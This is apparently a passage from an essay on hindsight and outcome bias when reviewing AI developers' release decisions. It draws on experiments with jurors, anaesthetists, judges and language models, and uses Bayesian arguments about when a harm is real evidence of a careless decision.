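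On this account, the two drivers with neglected brakes deserve equal blame, but only one must answer to a bereaved family. Likewise, the developer in the hospital case could owe the hospitals money and an explanation even though releasing the model was a sound decision. This won't persuade someone who still finds the unlucky driver more blameworthy after he has made amends. But it is the better position for a review of fault, because it lets reviewers take the harm seriously without treating luck as a measure of how well people decided.

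### How much of the blame comes from a changed estimate of risk

Hindsight bias may also explain some of the third premise's appeal. *Dissolving the Puzzle of Resultant Moral Luck* points out that a driver who hit a child wasn't unlucky if hitting one was relatively likely. Someone who overestimates that likelihood after the accident will mistake bad luck for extra carelessness.

Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, examined this in ten experiments with 2,043 people. In the main story, a strawberry farmer houses her workers near a river that flooded two years earlier. She believes it won't flood this year and spends the flood protection money on new kitchens. In one ending the river stays low, and in the other a flood kills a worker and his two children. Participants judged how likely a flood had been, whether the farmer had good reasons to expect none,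 whether she should have been aware of a substantial risk (the test of negligence), and how much blame and punishment she deserved.

When each person read only one ending, those who read about the flood judged the farmer more harshly on all these measures, with effects of d = 0.70 on blame and 1.18 on punishment. The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of each effect passed through intermediate judgements. Nearly all of the effect on blame passed through people's view of what the farmer had reason to expect, and much of that continued through negligence. Those who knew about the flood thought she had less reason to feel safe, so they considered her more negligent and blamed her more. Only about a third of the effect on punishment passed through judgements of probability and negligence, and the rest appeared to come directly from the deaths.

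Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, also traced outcome effects to negligence and differing estimates of probability. Nobes et al. (2023) found that people usually assigned heavy punishment for an accident only when they saw both negligence and a bad result. Nobes et al. discuss whether this reflects hindsight bias or a more rational updating of judgement, since a flood could reasonably make someone think that floods were more likely than they had assumed.

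Kneer and Skoczeń tested whether people endorse the difference by showing 84 participants both endings side by side. More than 60% gave the two farmers identical blame, but only 49% gave them identical punishment. In a second story, about a man who speeds through a crossing, the figures were 86% and 48%. They conclude that the outcome effect on blame is a bias by people's own standards. They also conclude that philosophers have overstated the puzzle of moral luck, because most people don't share the intuition behind the third premise. Majority opinion can't settle who deserves blame, but it weakens an argument that relies on the premise seeming natural.

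Mediation analysis has a weakness here because everyone answered the questions in the same order, with probability first and blame near the end, and may have adjusted their later answers to match their earlier ones. A stronger test is to fix the probability and see whether the effect on blame disappears. In another experiment, participants read that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood at 5%. The ending then made no significant difference to judged probability or negligence, but its effect on blame fell only from 0.70 to 0.38. In the story about the speeding driver, a similar statement reduced the effect on blame from 0.52 to 0.40.

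The remaining blame looks like outcome bias in the strict sense, because participants were told the probability and the outcome still affected their judgments. But more than half of them put the chance of a flood above the expert's 5%, so some of the remaining effect may be hindsight bias. Changed estimates of risk could therefore account for anywhere from about a quarter to nearly all of the blame. If reviewers of the hospital case behave like these participants, printing the agreed 1% in their file won't ensure that they judge the release by that figure.

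## Whether judges, experts and AI models escape the biases, and what reduces them

Most participants in these experiments were students or online volunteers. The people who review an AI developer's decisions are more likely to be engineers, regulators, lawyers or judges, and some will have a language model read the file. Training and professional duty might protect these reviewers from both biases. Researchers do not seem to have tested this on reviews of AI incidents, so the nearest evidence comes from studies of mock trials, doctors assessing other doctors' work, and judges ruling on hypothetical cases.

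### Mock jurors and a flood

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether jurors would condemn a decision that most people would have made themselves. They showed 76 Stanford students slides with a half-hour recording about a city's new drawbridge. In winter, ice or debris could jam under the bridge and flood the riverbank. Keeping an operator on duty to raise the bridge could prevent this, but would cost $100,000 a year. A flood would do $1 million of damage, so the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

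One group heard the evidence as members of a planning committee that had not yet decided whether to hire the operator. The other two heard almost identical testimony as jurors in a trial. In the trial, the city had decided against the operator, a barge had lodged under the bridge in the first winter, and a flooded bakery was suing. The judge told the jurors to use the probability "given the information available at the time". The evidence was mixed. In 60 years the river had never risen as high as the new bridge, and witnesses disagreed about how often boats broke loose in winter. But the city's own disaster commission had recommended that the city consider hiring a winter operator, much as a developer's file may contain a warning from its staff.

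| Group | Students | Share who thought the city should hire, or should have hired, the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Planning committee, before any flood | 25 | 24.0% |
| Jurors, after the flood | 26 | 57.7% |
| Jurors who also heard an instruction about hindsight | 25 | 56.0% |

Most jurors in each group would therefore have ruled against a city that followed the committee's majority. The jurors also estimated a higher chance of a flood than the committee did, which is consistent with hindsight bias.

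The students' estimates complicate that explanation. Among students who favoured the operator, the average estimate was almost the same on the committee (15.9%) as in the trial (17.8%). Among those who didn't, it was 7.0% on the committee and 6.5% in the trial. Some jurors may have reached a verdict first and then picked a number on the matching side of 10% to justify it, in which case part of the effect could be outcome bias. A reviewer may likewise choose a probability to fit a verdict, even when the report presents that probability as the reason for the verdict.

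The gap between the groups also can't show which group was right. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate the chance of something that has never happened, so the committee may have been too relaxed about the risk. They add that the jurors heard nothing about the plaintiff's burden of proof, which may have enlarged the gap. The experiment does establish that two groups who agree on the rule and hear nearly the same evidence can reach opposite majority decisions, depending on whether the harm has already occurred.

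### Doctors who review other doctors

Professional experience did not protect anaesthetists from bias in the best-known study of expert reviewers. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong and injured the patient, either temporarily or permanently. For each case they wrote a second version that changed only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 practising anaesthetists, who didn't know the purpose of the study, to rate the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge. Each reviewer saw only one version of any case.

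In 15 of the 21 pairs, the reviewers judged the same care significantly more harshly when the injury was permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one reduced the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28.

Every reviewer knew that something had gone wrong, and only the severity differed. Most reviews of AI incidents also begin with a known harm. If two developers make the same mistake in testing, and attackers use one model to deface a website and the other to shut down a hospital, the second developer is likely to be judged more harshly for its testing.

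We can't tell from the study which bias affected the anaesthetists' judgments, because they didn't estimate probabilities. They may also have taken a more serious injury as a sign of lapses that the description left out, and that inference would not necessarily be a mistake.

Experts may agree because they share the same bias. Cooper (1992), in *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, summarises a talk by Cheney about pairs of reviewers who independently examined the same files. The pairs showed fair to good agreement overall but only slight agreement when the injury was temporary. They agreed more when the injury was permanent, which could reflect a shared tendency to condemn care that ended badly. If two outside experts both call a release reckless after a serious attack, their agreement may therefore be weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be.

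Cheney concluded that individual expert opinion was a weak basis for deciding whether care met the standard, and suggested written practice guidelines. Research on judges gives some support to that idea.

### Judges

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, tested 167 US federal magistrate judges for five common errors of judgement, including hindsight bias, and found all five. To test for hindsight bias, the researchers described a prisoner who had sued over poor medical treatment. The trial court dismissed his claim and penalised him for bringing it, because he knew from an earlier case that it had no legal basis. He appealed. The researchers told each judge that the appeal had ended in one of three ways, then asked which of the three had been most likely on the facts.

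| What the judges read about the penalty | Chose "upheld" | Chose "overturned" | Chose "replaced by a lighter one" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The appeal court upheld it (54 judges) | 81.5% | 11.1% | 7.4% |
| The appeal court overturned it (54 judges) | 27.8% | 51.9% | 20.4% |
| The appeal court wanted a lighter one (57 judges) | 40.4% | 21.1% | 38.6% |

For each result, the judges who had read that it happened picked it much more often than the other judges did. The three rows would look alike if the reported result had made no difference.

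This is weaker evidence about judgements of fault than it may appear. The judges had to say which outcome had been most likely just after reading the actual one, so some may have repeated it. A sensible judge would also learn about the law from an appeal court's ruling.

A German experiment came closer to a review of fault. Oeberst and Goeckenjan (2016), as summarised in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, gave 84 judges a criminal case either with or without its outcome. The judges were about 31 on average and had one to eight years of trial experience. Those who knew the outcome thought the harm was more foreseeable and found the defendant negligent more often. Seeing the harm as more foreseeable accounted for the extra findings of negligence.

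The effect disappeared when the researchers asked whether some kind of harm had been foreseeable. They suspected that this question was too vague, and that judges who knew the outcome had that particular harm in mind while the others had to guess what was meant. Reviewers of AI decisions could run into the same ambiguity. Almost any developer can foresee that somebody will misuse a capable model, but it may not have been able to foresee a particular attack through a particular weakness. If a report only calls the harm "foreseeable", readers have to guess whether that means misuse in general or the specific attack.

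#### An exception: rulings on police searches

However, judges did well in a larger body of evidence. American police normally need probable cause to search a car, which means a reasonable belief that they will find evidence of a crime. A judge may assess this before the search, when an officer asks for a warrant, or after it, when a defendant wants the court to exclude what the police found. The legal standard is the same, but after the search the judge knows what was in the car.

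In an early experiment by the same three American researchers, judges read about an officer outside a rock concert who smelled what he took for burnt methamphetamine coming from a car. He looked inside and saw eye drops, a local map and some empty beer cans. Some of the judges had to decide whether to issue a warrant, and 23.9% of them found probable cause. The others read that the officer had searched without a warrant and discovered ten pounds of methamphetamine and a gun used in a murder that day. Of this group, 27.7% found probable cause, and the difference was not statistically significant.

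Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2011), in *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight*, then ran three experiments with 900 state and federal judges. Again, rulings made before and after the search were similar, but the judges showed hindsight bias when they estimated what the search had been likely to find.

Laypeople do worse on similar questions. Kamin and Rachlinski describe an experiment by Casper, Benedict and Perry in which students and adults called for jury service considered a claim against police officers for an illegal search. Both groups sympathised more with the person suing when the search had found nothing than when it had found damning evidence. *Search and Reflect* (Marshall, Brank and Groscup, 2024) reports an experiment in which participants were more likely to find probable cause when they knew the outcome, whether it was expected or surprising.

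The judges' success doesn't come from a general ability to ignore information. In other experiments by the same American team, judges had trouble disregarding a settlement demand, a conversation protected by lawyer-client privilege and a party's old criminal convictions. This information influenced them even after they had been reminded that it was inadmissible or had ruled so themselves.

The researchers have suggested two reasons why searches are different. First, a dense and familiar body of case law governs probable cause, while judges have wide discretion over penalties for baseless claims. Complicated rules may make a judge realize that a first impression could be wrong. Second, judges had to make a ruling in the search problem but a prediction in the appeal problem.

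The German results cast doubt on the second reason as a complete explanation, because those judges were also making legal findings. A difference between the legal rules may explain more. Under German negligence law, judges must decide whether the harm was foreseeable, so an inflated sense of foreseeability directly affects the verdict. A judge who rules on a search can instead compare the smell and the beer cans with what earlier courts have accepted, and so relies less on a personal estimate of the odds. This explanation fits both sets of results, but no experiment has tested it by giving judges the same case under different rules.

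If it is right, reviewers of AI decisions are currently at a disadvantage, since there are few settled precedents for what counts as enough testing before a release. A developer's safety framework can supply some. Knowing about a later attack can't easily bias a reviewer's finding on whether the company ran a test its own rules required. Deciding whether the test was good enough still calls for judgement, and reviewers are as vulnerable to bias in that decision as the German judges were.

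The two groups also disagree about what causes hindsight bias. The American researchers describe it mainly as an intuitive reaction that careful thought can override. Oeberst and Goeckenjan argue that it results from careful thought, because people work hard to explain why something happened and end up with an explanation that makes it seem inevitable. The earlier finding that people stopped showing the bias while they held an eight-digit number in mind gives this view some support, although that experiment had problems. If Oeberst and Goeckenjan are right, giving reviewers more time and more documents won't make them fairer unless they use the time to consider how things could have gone differently.

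No one knows how often these biases change real verdicts. In *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017) call judges excellent decision-makers on the whole, but vulnerable to systematic errors. They think the research has probably focused too much on judges' failings, and say the research offers no usable estimate of how many cases are wrongly decided.

### Remedies, from the best supported to the worst

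Keeping the outcome from the reviewer is the best-supported way to reduce these biases. Someone who doesn't know how a decision turned out can't be influenced by the result, and the comparison groups in these experiments weren't told it. But the outcome is hard to withhold in practice. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split trials so that jurors decide on negligence before they learn the outcome. They think this may be the only way to remove hindsight bias completely, but point out that jurors would probably still know that an accident had occurred. They cite two studies in which split trials may have led juries to find less liability. This doesn't necessarily show less bias, because a jury that hears less about the harm may also miss something relevant to fault.

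Oeberst and Goeckenjan consider split trials impossible in Germany, where a negligence offence requires proof that the defendant caused a foreseeable harm. They suggest withholding the outcome from expert witnesses instead, so that a medical expert would receive only the information the doctor had at the time. They concede that this can't work in a highly publicised case. Many AI incidents that lead to a formal review will also be well known.

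Disguising a well-known case may sometimes keep reviewers from recognising it and recalling the outcome. Gordon (2014), in *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field*, describes a training exercise for Israeli intelligence cadets. They receive reports very similar to those available before the surprise attack that began the Yom Kippur War in 1973, changed just enough to hide their source, and estimate the chance of an attack. Israelis commonly remember the war as a gross intelligence failure, yet year after year the cadets fail to predict the attack. Gordon heard this from colleagues who had served in the intelligence corps and gives no scores, so it is only an anecdote. A blind test of this kind would still be a fair way to check a critic's claim that anyone could have seen the harm coming.

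The next measure is to require reviewers to write down reasons why something else could have happened. Kamin and Rachlinski report that this reduced the bias in an experiment by Arkes and colleagues (1988), where participants had to state such reasons, and in one by Davies (1987), where participants listed facts that supported various possible outcomes. It did not reliably remove the bias. Oeberst and Goeckenjan rate it among the most effective measures, but noted in 2016 that nobody had yet tried it on judges deciding criminal negligence.

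The list should be short, because Roese and Vohs reported that struggling to find ten alternatives can make the bias worse. In the hospital case, a reviewer might write down two or three ways the year could have passed without incident. The criminals might have chosen another tool, or the developer might have noticed and blocked their accounts. Each alternative should be based on evidence in the file.

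Giving reviewers a credible estimate of the risk has narrower support. In Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments, experts' risk estimates weakened the outcome's effect on blame, but much of the effect remained. In the 2022 study of hindsight and memory, asking people for a second estimate, from before the event, also lowered their answers. Both methods take little effort, but the first requires a trustworthy estimate made in time, and a developer's own may not qualify.

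Detailed rules rank lower as a way to reduce these biases because there is only indirect evidence that they caused the 900 judges to rule evenly, though the evidence that the judges did so is strong.

There is little evidence that a committee corrects its members' hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski wrote in 1995 that the effects of group deliberation on the bias were unknown. Discussion can cancel out errors that differ from person to person, as when one member overrates a risk and another underrates it. It is less likely to remove an error that all members share, and they are likely to share hindsight bias if they all know about the attack. A committee may help more if some members are not told about the attack and give their opinions first.

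Warnings and exhortations have the worst record. According to Kamin and Rachlinski, researchers had by 1995 tried and failed to reduce the bias by urging people to make more effort, paying them for unbiased answers, making the task more personally relevant and telling them about the bias.

The instruction in the drawbridge trial did more than warn jurors. At the start, the judge asked them to consider how the events could have turned out differently. The city's lawyer then asked them to imagine that no flood had come and that the city had paid someone to sit in a booth all winter. At the end, the judge reminded them that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and asked them to think of all the ways the accident might have happened differently or not at all. With the instruction, 56.0% of jurors held the city liable, compared with 57.7% without it.

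Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that jurors may have missed or ignored the instruction during a long trial. They also point out that the successful experiments made people produce alternatives, while their jurors only had to think about them. They propose a verdict form with space to write the alternatives down. Asking jurors to think of "all the ways" may also have been a poor choice, because people who struggle to list ten alternatives can show more hindsight bias.

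The experiment was too small to prove the instruction useless. With about 25 people in each group, a standard calculation puts the instruction's true effect between a fall of 29 percentage points in findings of liability and a rise of 25. Knowing about the flood had raised those findings by 34 points, so the data are compatible with an instruction that removed most of the bias. One law-review experiment reported that a prompt given before the trial was highly effective. The long list of earlier failures is a better reason than the flood experiment to distrust instructions that ask only for a change of attitude.

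Nearly all of these techniques were designed for hindsight bias, and outcome bias may need something else. Baron and Hershey's students believed that outcomes shouldn't count but still rated decisions higher when they turned out well, so the belief alone is not enough. Showing people both a good and a bad outcome of the same decision is more promising. It led most of Kneer and Skoczeń's participants to assign equal blame, though it had less effect on punishment. After a bad outcome, a reviewer can imitate this by also writing the verdict that the same file would have deserved if nothing had gone wrong, and then justifying any difference between the two verdicts.

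### Language models as reviewers

Language models also appear to be swayed by knowing the outcome, even though they have no reputation to protect and no memory of the news coverage unless it was in their training data. Few studies have compared how a model judges someone else's decision with and without the outcome. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which Almeida and colleagues replicated an experiment on legal responsibility and found much larger hindsight effects in models than in people. It also cites Matsuura and colleagues (2026), who found that models' judgements shifted when they saw a patient's complete clinical history, including what came later.

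Nakayashiki's own experiment, run in October 2026, tested what models learn from bad luck. Many AI agents now write themselves notes after a task and read them before the next one. In each of 256 invented situations, an agent could choose between two tools. A log of several hundred runs showed that one tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. In the main test, the agent had sensibly used the better tool, but it happened to fail. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson, the full log and the result of the last run, and chose a tool for the next one.

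Across 11 models, the fresh sessions picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time after reading the lesson. When an irrelevant note replaced the lesson, they did so 0.4% of the time, even though they still had information about the failure. The lesson was advice based on one unlucky run, and it added no observations to those already in the log and the last result.

Only part of this was clearly a mistake. In half of the situations, the log included a note that failures were independent, so one failure was no reason to expect another. The lesson still made models choose the worse tool about 4 percentage points more often, which was a clear mistake. In the other half, the increase was about 18 points, but the log had no information about whether failures were independent, so a model could reasonably suspect that the better tool had developed a fault.

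The models also differed widely, so a reviewer can't assume that a finding about one applies to another. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in the main comparisons, while Qwen 3.8 Max chose it 39.1% of the time after reading its own lesson. In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that a single failure was normal variation and "does not show the selection was wrong".

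Lucky successes had almost no such effect. When the agent had used the worse tool and it worked by luck, later sessions chose that tool 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. These models overreacted to bad luck but were hardly misled by good luck, at least when they had a clear record of each tool's reliability, and few developers have a record that clear for the risks of releasing a new model.

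Nakayashiki tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. The first added an instruction to judge the decision only by what was known before the outcome, and to recommend a change only if the decision had been unsound. This lowered the rate of bad choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. The second used the same neutral instruction after successes and failures and let the model say that nothing needed to change, which lowered the rate to 3.1%. As in the evidence on people, changing the task seems to help more than appealing for fairness, although the study did not formally compare the two changes and the second altered two things at once. Neither change worked for every model, and both had little effect on Mistral Large 4.

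Companies could also apply the second change to their human reviews. An incident report template that requires "lessons learned" and "corrective actions" implies that somebody decided badly. It would no longer imply this if reviewers had the option to conclude that the decision was sound and the procedure should stay as it is.

General remedies for bias in AI models have had mixed results. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that self-blinding, in which a model hides potentially biasing information from itself, reduced bias. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) found that asking a model for several estimates instead of one did not consistently reduce bias.

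An investigator can test a model's bias on the very case under review by starting many fresh sessions, giving half of them the file with the attack and half the file without it, and measuring how far the verdicts differ. This is a practical advantage over human reviewers, who can't forget the attack once they have read about it.

That test works only if the sessions meant to exclude the outcome really do exclude it. *HindsightBench* (2026), an auditing method applied to 15 models from seven companies, deals with cases where they don't. A model asked to reason about a decision from September 2008 as though it were still that month may draw on training data about the financial crisis without this showing in its answer. Removing names doesn't solve the problem, since earlier research found that models kept their advantage on anonymised material. In another study, trading agents built on language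 models lost half of their risk-adjusted returns when tested on dates after their training data ended.

A model can therefore fail as a blind reviewer even if nobody tells it the outcome. For a well-known AI incident, investigators would need a model whose training data stopped before the news broke. The cutoff date a developer announces may not be reliable enough, and *HindsightBench* instead estimates from a model's behaviour when its knowledge ends.

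## When a bad outcome is real evidence of a bad decision

Reviewers who always ignored the outcome would discard evidence. Careless decisions cause harm more often than careful ones, so harm gives a reviewer who can't see how the developer decided some reason to suspect carelessness. Baron and Hershey accepted this in the same paper that reported these experiments. They thought an outcome could properly change a reviewer's beliefs about what only the decision-maker knew at the time, which they called "Actor Information". If a reviewer knows only that a space shuttle has crashed, a badly made decision is a reasonable first hypothesis. In *Judgment by outcomes*, Hershey and Baron (1992) applied the same reasoning to what the decision-maker ought to have known. When the decision-maker ought to have known more than the reviewer does, they wrote, "outcome can be a valid, albeit imperfect, indicator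 of decision quality".

Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, explains how an accident can be evidence of what a company knew. An accident is a reason to raise our estimate of how dangerous a product was. A company that designed and tested the product probably had some idea of the danger, so the higher estimate is also a reason to think the company knew about it. This inference works only if the company was in a position to know and may now be unable or unwilling to reveal everything it knew.

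Sanchirico illustrates this with a proposed experiment. An experimenter fills one urn with 75 red balls and 25 black ones, fills another with 25 red and 75 black, and tosses a coin to pick one of the urns. The experimenter draws a ball from it and shows the ball only to a group of insiders. The outsiders don't see the ball, so they should put the chance that it was red at 50%. The experimenter returns the ball, then draws a red one in front of everyone. The urn is now 75% likely to be the mostly red one, so the outsiders should raise the chance that the insiders saw red to 62.5%. In the same way, an explosion in a customer's microwave oven is evidence about how often such ovens exploded in the maker's laboratory.

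### How far one harm should move a reviewer

Suppose developers make 100 release decisions. Twenty are careless and each have a 5% chance of causing harm, and 80 are careful and each have a 1% chance. On average, the careless decisions lead to 1 harm and the careful ones to 0.8. If a release causes harm and the reviewer knows nothing else about it, the chance that the decision was careless is 1 in 1.8, or about 56%, up from 20% before the harm.

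Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer and is easiest to use with odds. The odds of carelessness start at 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the harm is after a careless decision than after a careful one, which is 5% divided by 1%, or 5. The rule is:

**odds after the harm = odds before the harm × likelihood ratio**

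Multiplying 1 to 4 by 5 gives 5 to 4, which is a probability of 5/9, or 56%.

If no harm follows, the likelihood ratio is 95% divided by 99%, or 0.96, and the probability of carelessness falls only from 20% to about 19%. *Hindsight Evidence*, a law review essay by Wittlin, works through a case where good outcomes are more informative. Half of the decisions are bad, and 75% of the bad ones end badly, compared with 25% of the good ones. A bad outcome then raises the probability of a bad decision from 50% to 75%, and a good outcome lowers it to 25%. Serious AI harms are likely to be much rarer than the bad outcomes in Wittlin's example, so reviewers can learn more from one harm than from one release without harm.

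Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, objected that Hershey and Baron's argument was a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent", the fallacy of reasoning that because carelessness leads to harm, a harm must have come from carelessness. The objection would apply to a reviewer who treated the harm as proof of carelessness. A reviewer who applies Bayes' rule treats it only as evidence, and in this example would still find a 44% chance that the developer was careful.

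The answer also depends heavily on how common carelessness was, and nobody has measured this for AI releases. If 5% of decisions were careless, harm would raise the probability that a given decision was careless to 21%, and if half were, to 83%. Legal scholars disagree about what probability a court should start from. Wittlin reports that Richard Posner and Edward Cheng argue that a civil trial should begin at even odds, because that treats both sides equally. Wittlin would prefer that jurors start from the general rate of wrongdoing and then adjust for the injury.

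A reviewer's starting estimate of the share of AI releases that are careless has to cover all releases, not just those that ended in harm. In the example, 56% of harmful releases were careless. A reviewer who starts from 56%, perhaps after studying past incidents, and then multiplies the odds by five because of the harm will count the harm twice and reach 86%.

### When the record already shows how the developer decided

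The outcome adds less evidence about a decision when the record from the time of the decision is more complete. Suppose a single test explains the whole difference in risk between careless and careful developers. A release has a 5.5% chance of causing harm if the developer skipped the test and a 0.5% chance if the developer ran it. Of the 20 careless developers, 18 skipped it, as did 8 of the 80 careful ones, who reasonably believed that another test covered the same weakness. The average risks are still 5% for careless developers and 1% for careful ones.

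| What the record shows about the test | Chance of carelessness before counting the harm | Correct likelihood ratio for the harm | Chance after counting the harm correctly | Chance if the reviewer uses a ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 5 | 56% | 56% |
| The developer skipped it | 69% | 1 | 69% | 92% |
| The developer ran it | 3% | 1 | 3% | 12% |

Among the 26 developers that skipped the test, the careless and the careful were equally likely to cause harm, so the harm doesn't help tell them apart. A reviewer who still multiplies the odds of carelessness by five counts the skipped test twice, once from the file and again through the harm, which was more common among careless developers only because more of them had skipped the test. The same mistake makes developers that ran the test look four times as likely to have been careless as they were.

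Most real records are partial. A file may show that staff ran a test but not how hard they tried to break the model. If a careless release with such a file is twice as likely to cause harm as a careful one, the likelihood ratio is 2, and harm raises a 20% probability that the release was careless to 33%. Sanchirico accepts that an outcome would add nothing if we could establish by other means everything the defendant knew.

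Interviews can lead a reviewer to count the outcome twice without noticing. The forum post *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* argues that people who are unsure what they used to think can reasonably let later events influence their reconstruction of it. A commenter objected that a past estimate is fixed, and that changing it to fit later information is far from rational. Even if the post is right, an engineer who remembers being worried may be partly inferring the worry from the accident. If so, a reviewer who treats both the memory and the accident as evidence is partly counting the accident twice.

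### Missing and redacted records

If the page about the test is missing, the top row of the table applies again, and the harm raises the probability of carelessness from 20% to 56%. Someone who reads a redacted report, as METR's public readers sometimes must, therefore has more reason to treat the outcome as evidence than an investigator who has seen the whole file. The two can reasonably reach different verdicts on the same decision, but the investigator's should prevail because it is based on better evidence.

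A developer's refusal to produce a record can also be evidence. If careless developers withhold such records twice as often as careful ones, the odds of carelessness double again, and the probability rises to 71%. But companies also have innocent reasons to withhold records, such as keeping the details of an attack from other attackers. If careful developers would have withheld the record just as often, its absence is not further evidence of carelessness, though the harm is still stronger evidence than it would be if reviewers had the record.

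An old legal doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), covers this situation. It lets a jury infer negligence from the type of accident alone, as when surgeons leave a sponge inside a patient. Wittlin explains that courts developed it when injured people had no way to obtain the defendant's evidence, and that the doctrine pressured defendants to produce that evidence. Wittlin expects counting outcomes as evidence to "smoke out" better evidence in the same way.

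Reviewers could weaken developers' incentive to write less down by giving a harm its full weight as evidence when the record is thin, and much less when the record shows careful work. Good records would then protect a careful developer. A careless developer would still do better with no record, because a file that shows a skipped test is more damaging than an empty one. Reviewers can reduce that advantage by treating missing records as evidence of carelessness when any careful developer would have kept them.

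### When a one-in-ten-thousand event happens

Suppose a developer put the chance of some harm at 1 in 10,000, and the harm occurs. Either the developer was extremely unlucky or the estimate was too low. Beforehand, a reviewer might have been 90% confident in the estimate, while allowing a 9% chance that the true risk was 1 in 1,000 and a 1% chance that it was 1 in 100. The harm is ten times as probable at 1 in 1,000 as at 1 in 10,000, and a hundred times as probable at 1 in 100. Multiplying each probability by its risk, and rescaling so that they add up to 100%, gives:

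| True risk | Reviewer's confidence before the harm | Reviewer's confidence after the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 32% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 36% |

After the bad outcome, a reviewer who had trusted the risk estimate should think it was probably too low. Wittlin describes the same method for a toaster that explodes. The reviewer assigns a probability to each possible level of risk, updates those probabilities based on the explosion, and adds up the ones for risks above the limit for unreasonable risk, such as 1 in 10,000.

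How much a bad outcome changes a reviewer's risk estimate depends on how much the reviewer doubted the estimate beforehand. Someone who was completely certain of it wouldn't change it at all, but that much certainty would be hard to defend for a new AI model. If the estimate came from trials alone, the developer would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the risk per trial was below 1 in 10,000. An estimate based on an argument can be wrong because the argument is flawed, and the chance of a flaw may easily be higher than 1 in 10,000.

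An estimate can be too low without being careless. Wittlin points out that a bad outcome is evidence of an unreasonable estimate only if it shows that the estimate was wrong, and if the error is itself evidence that the estimate was unreasonable. In Wittlin's example, a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain for a Saturday that stays dry. If no meteorologist could have understood what the weather did, a reasonable forecaster would have been no more likely to get it right, so the dry day is no evidence that this forecaster was unreasonable. If nobody knows why it stayed dry, the dry day may be weak evidence. A reviewer of the 1 in 10,000 estimate should likewise check how the developer arrived at it, and whether competent staff with the same information would have chosen a similar figure.

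### Harms that reveal little about the decision

Once the reviewer knows the risk, the harm has no bearing on whether the risk was acceptable. Wittlin imagines a father who manages his children's money and bets half of it on black at roulette, with a 52.6% chance of losing. Whether the bet is prudent is a question of judgement, and the answer is the same whether he wins or loses. In the hospital case, the attack can be evidence that the risk was higher than the developer's 1%. But if independent experts have established that it was 1%, the attack can't help anyone decide whether 1% was too high.

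The size of a loss can be evidence of whether the decision was bad. Wittlin compares three advisers who recommended "safe" investments that then lost 2%, 40% and 99% of their value. Competent advice often leads to a small loss but seldom to a large one, and a nearly total loss may even suggest fraud. The kind of harm can matter more than its size. A sponge left in a patient is stronger evidence of malpractice than a fatal heart attack after surgery, because careful surgical teams almost never leave sponges behind, but their patients sometimes have heart attacks.

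A reviewer of an AI developer's decision should pay more attention to how an attack worked than to how much damage it did. The damage depends partly on whether the attackers chose a website or a hospital, which may have nothing to do with how well the developer tested its model. But if the attack exploited a weakness that any standard test would have found, that points to carelessness even when the damage was slight.

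### Did the experiments mistake good reasoning for bias?

If outcomes can be evidence, some participants in the bias experiments may have been reasoning well, a possibility Sanchirico raises about several of the experiments. In the drawbridge trial, jurors could have assumed that the city, having built and operated the bridge, knew things the jurors had not been told, such as what tended to get caught under it. Participants in Baron and Hershey's medical cases could also have assumed that the doctor knew things they had not been told.

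Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, goes further and argues that it is often rational to find an outcome more foreseeable after learning that it happened. Let H be the claim that the outcome would occur, and S the strength with which someone's evidence supported H at the time, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hedden counts a person as showing hindsight bias if, for some threshold t:

**P(S > t | H) > P(S > t)**

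In words, after learning that H is true, the person is more confident that the evidence strongly supported H. Hedden gives two reasons why this can be correct. First, outsiders rarely have all the evidence. Since evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, the outcome is a reason to think that the evidence they haven't seen pointed towards that outcome. Second, even an outsider who has every document may be unsure what they support.

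Hedden illustrates this uncertainty with a person who is analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer but can't remember how to write one formula. One version of the formula gives someone exposed to the chemical a 99.9% chance of cancer, and the other gives a 0.1% chance. The analyst considers both versions equally likely to be right, then learns that an exposed person got the cancer. By Bayes' rule, the analyst should now be 99.9% confident in the version that gave the higher figure, although the data haven't changed. Hedden also appeals to a symmetry in probability. If learning that the evidence strongly supports a hypothesis should make us more confident in the hypothesis, then learning that the hypothesis is true should make us more confident that the evidence strongly supports it.

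A perfect reasoner might always know what the evidence supports and so not need the outcome as a clue. Hedden doubts that even perfect reasoners would be so certain, and replies that less-than-perfect people should in any case revise their view of what the evidence supported once they learn the outcome. This seems right, but it is less useful for judging fault. If the reviewer needed the outcome to see what the data meant, the developer's staff may have been unable to see it beforehand. Hedden answers that people's beliefs usually follow their evidence at least roughly. But they are least likely to do so when the evidence is hard to interpret, which is when a reviewer would most need the outcome as a clue.

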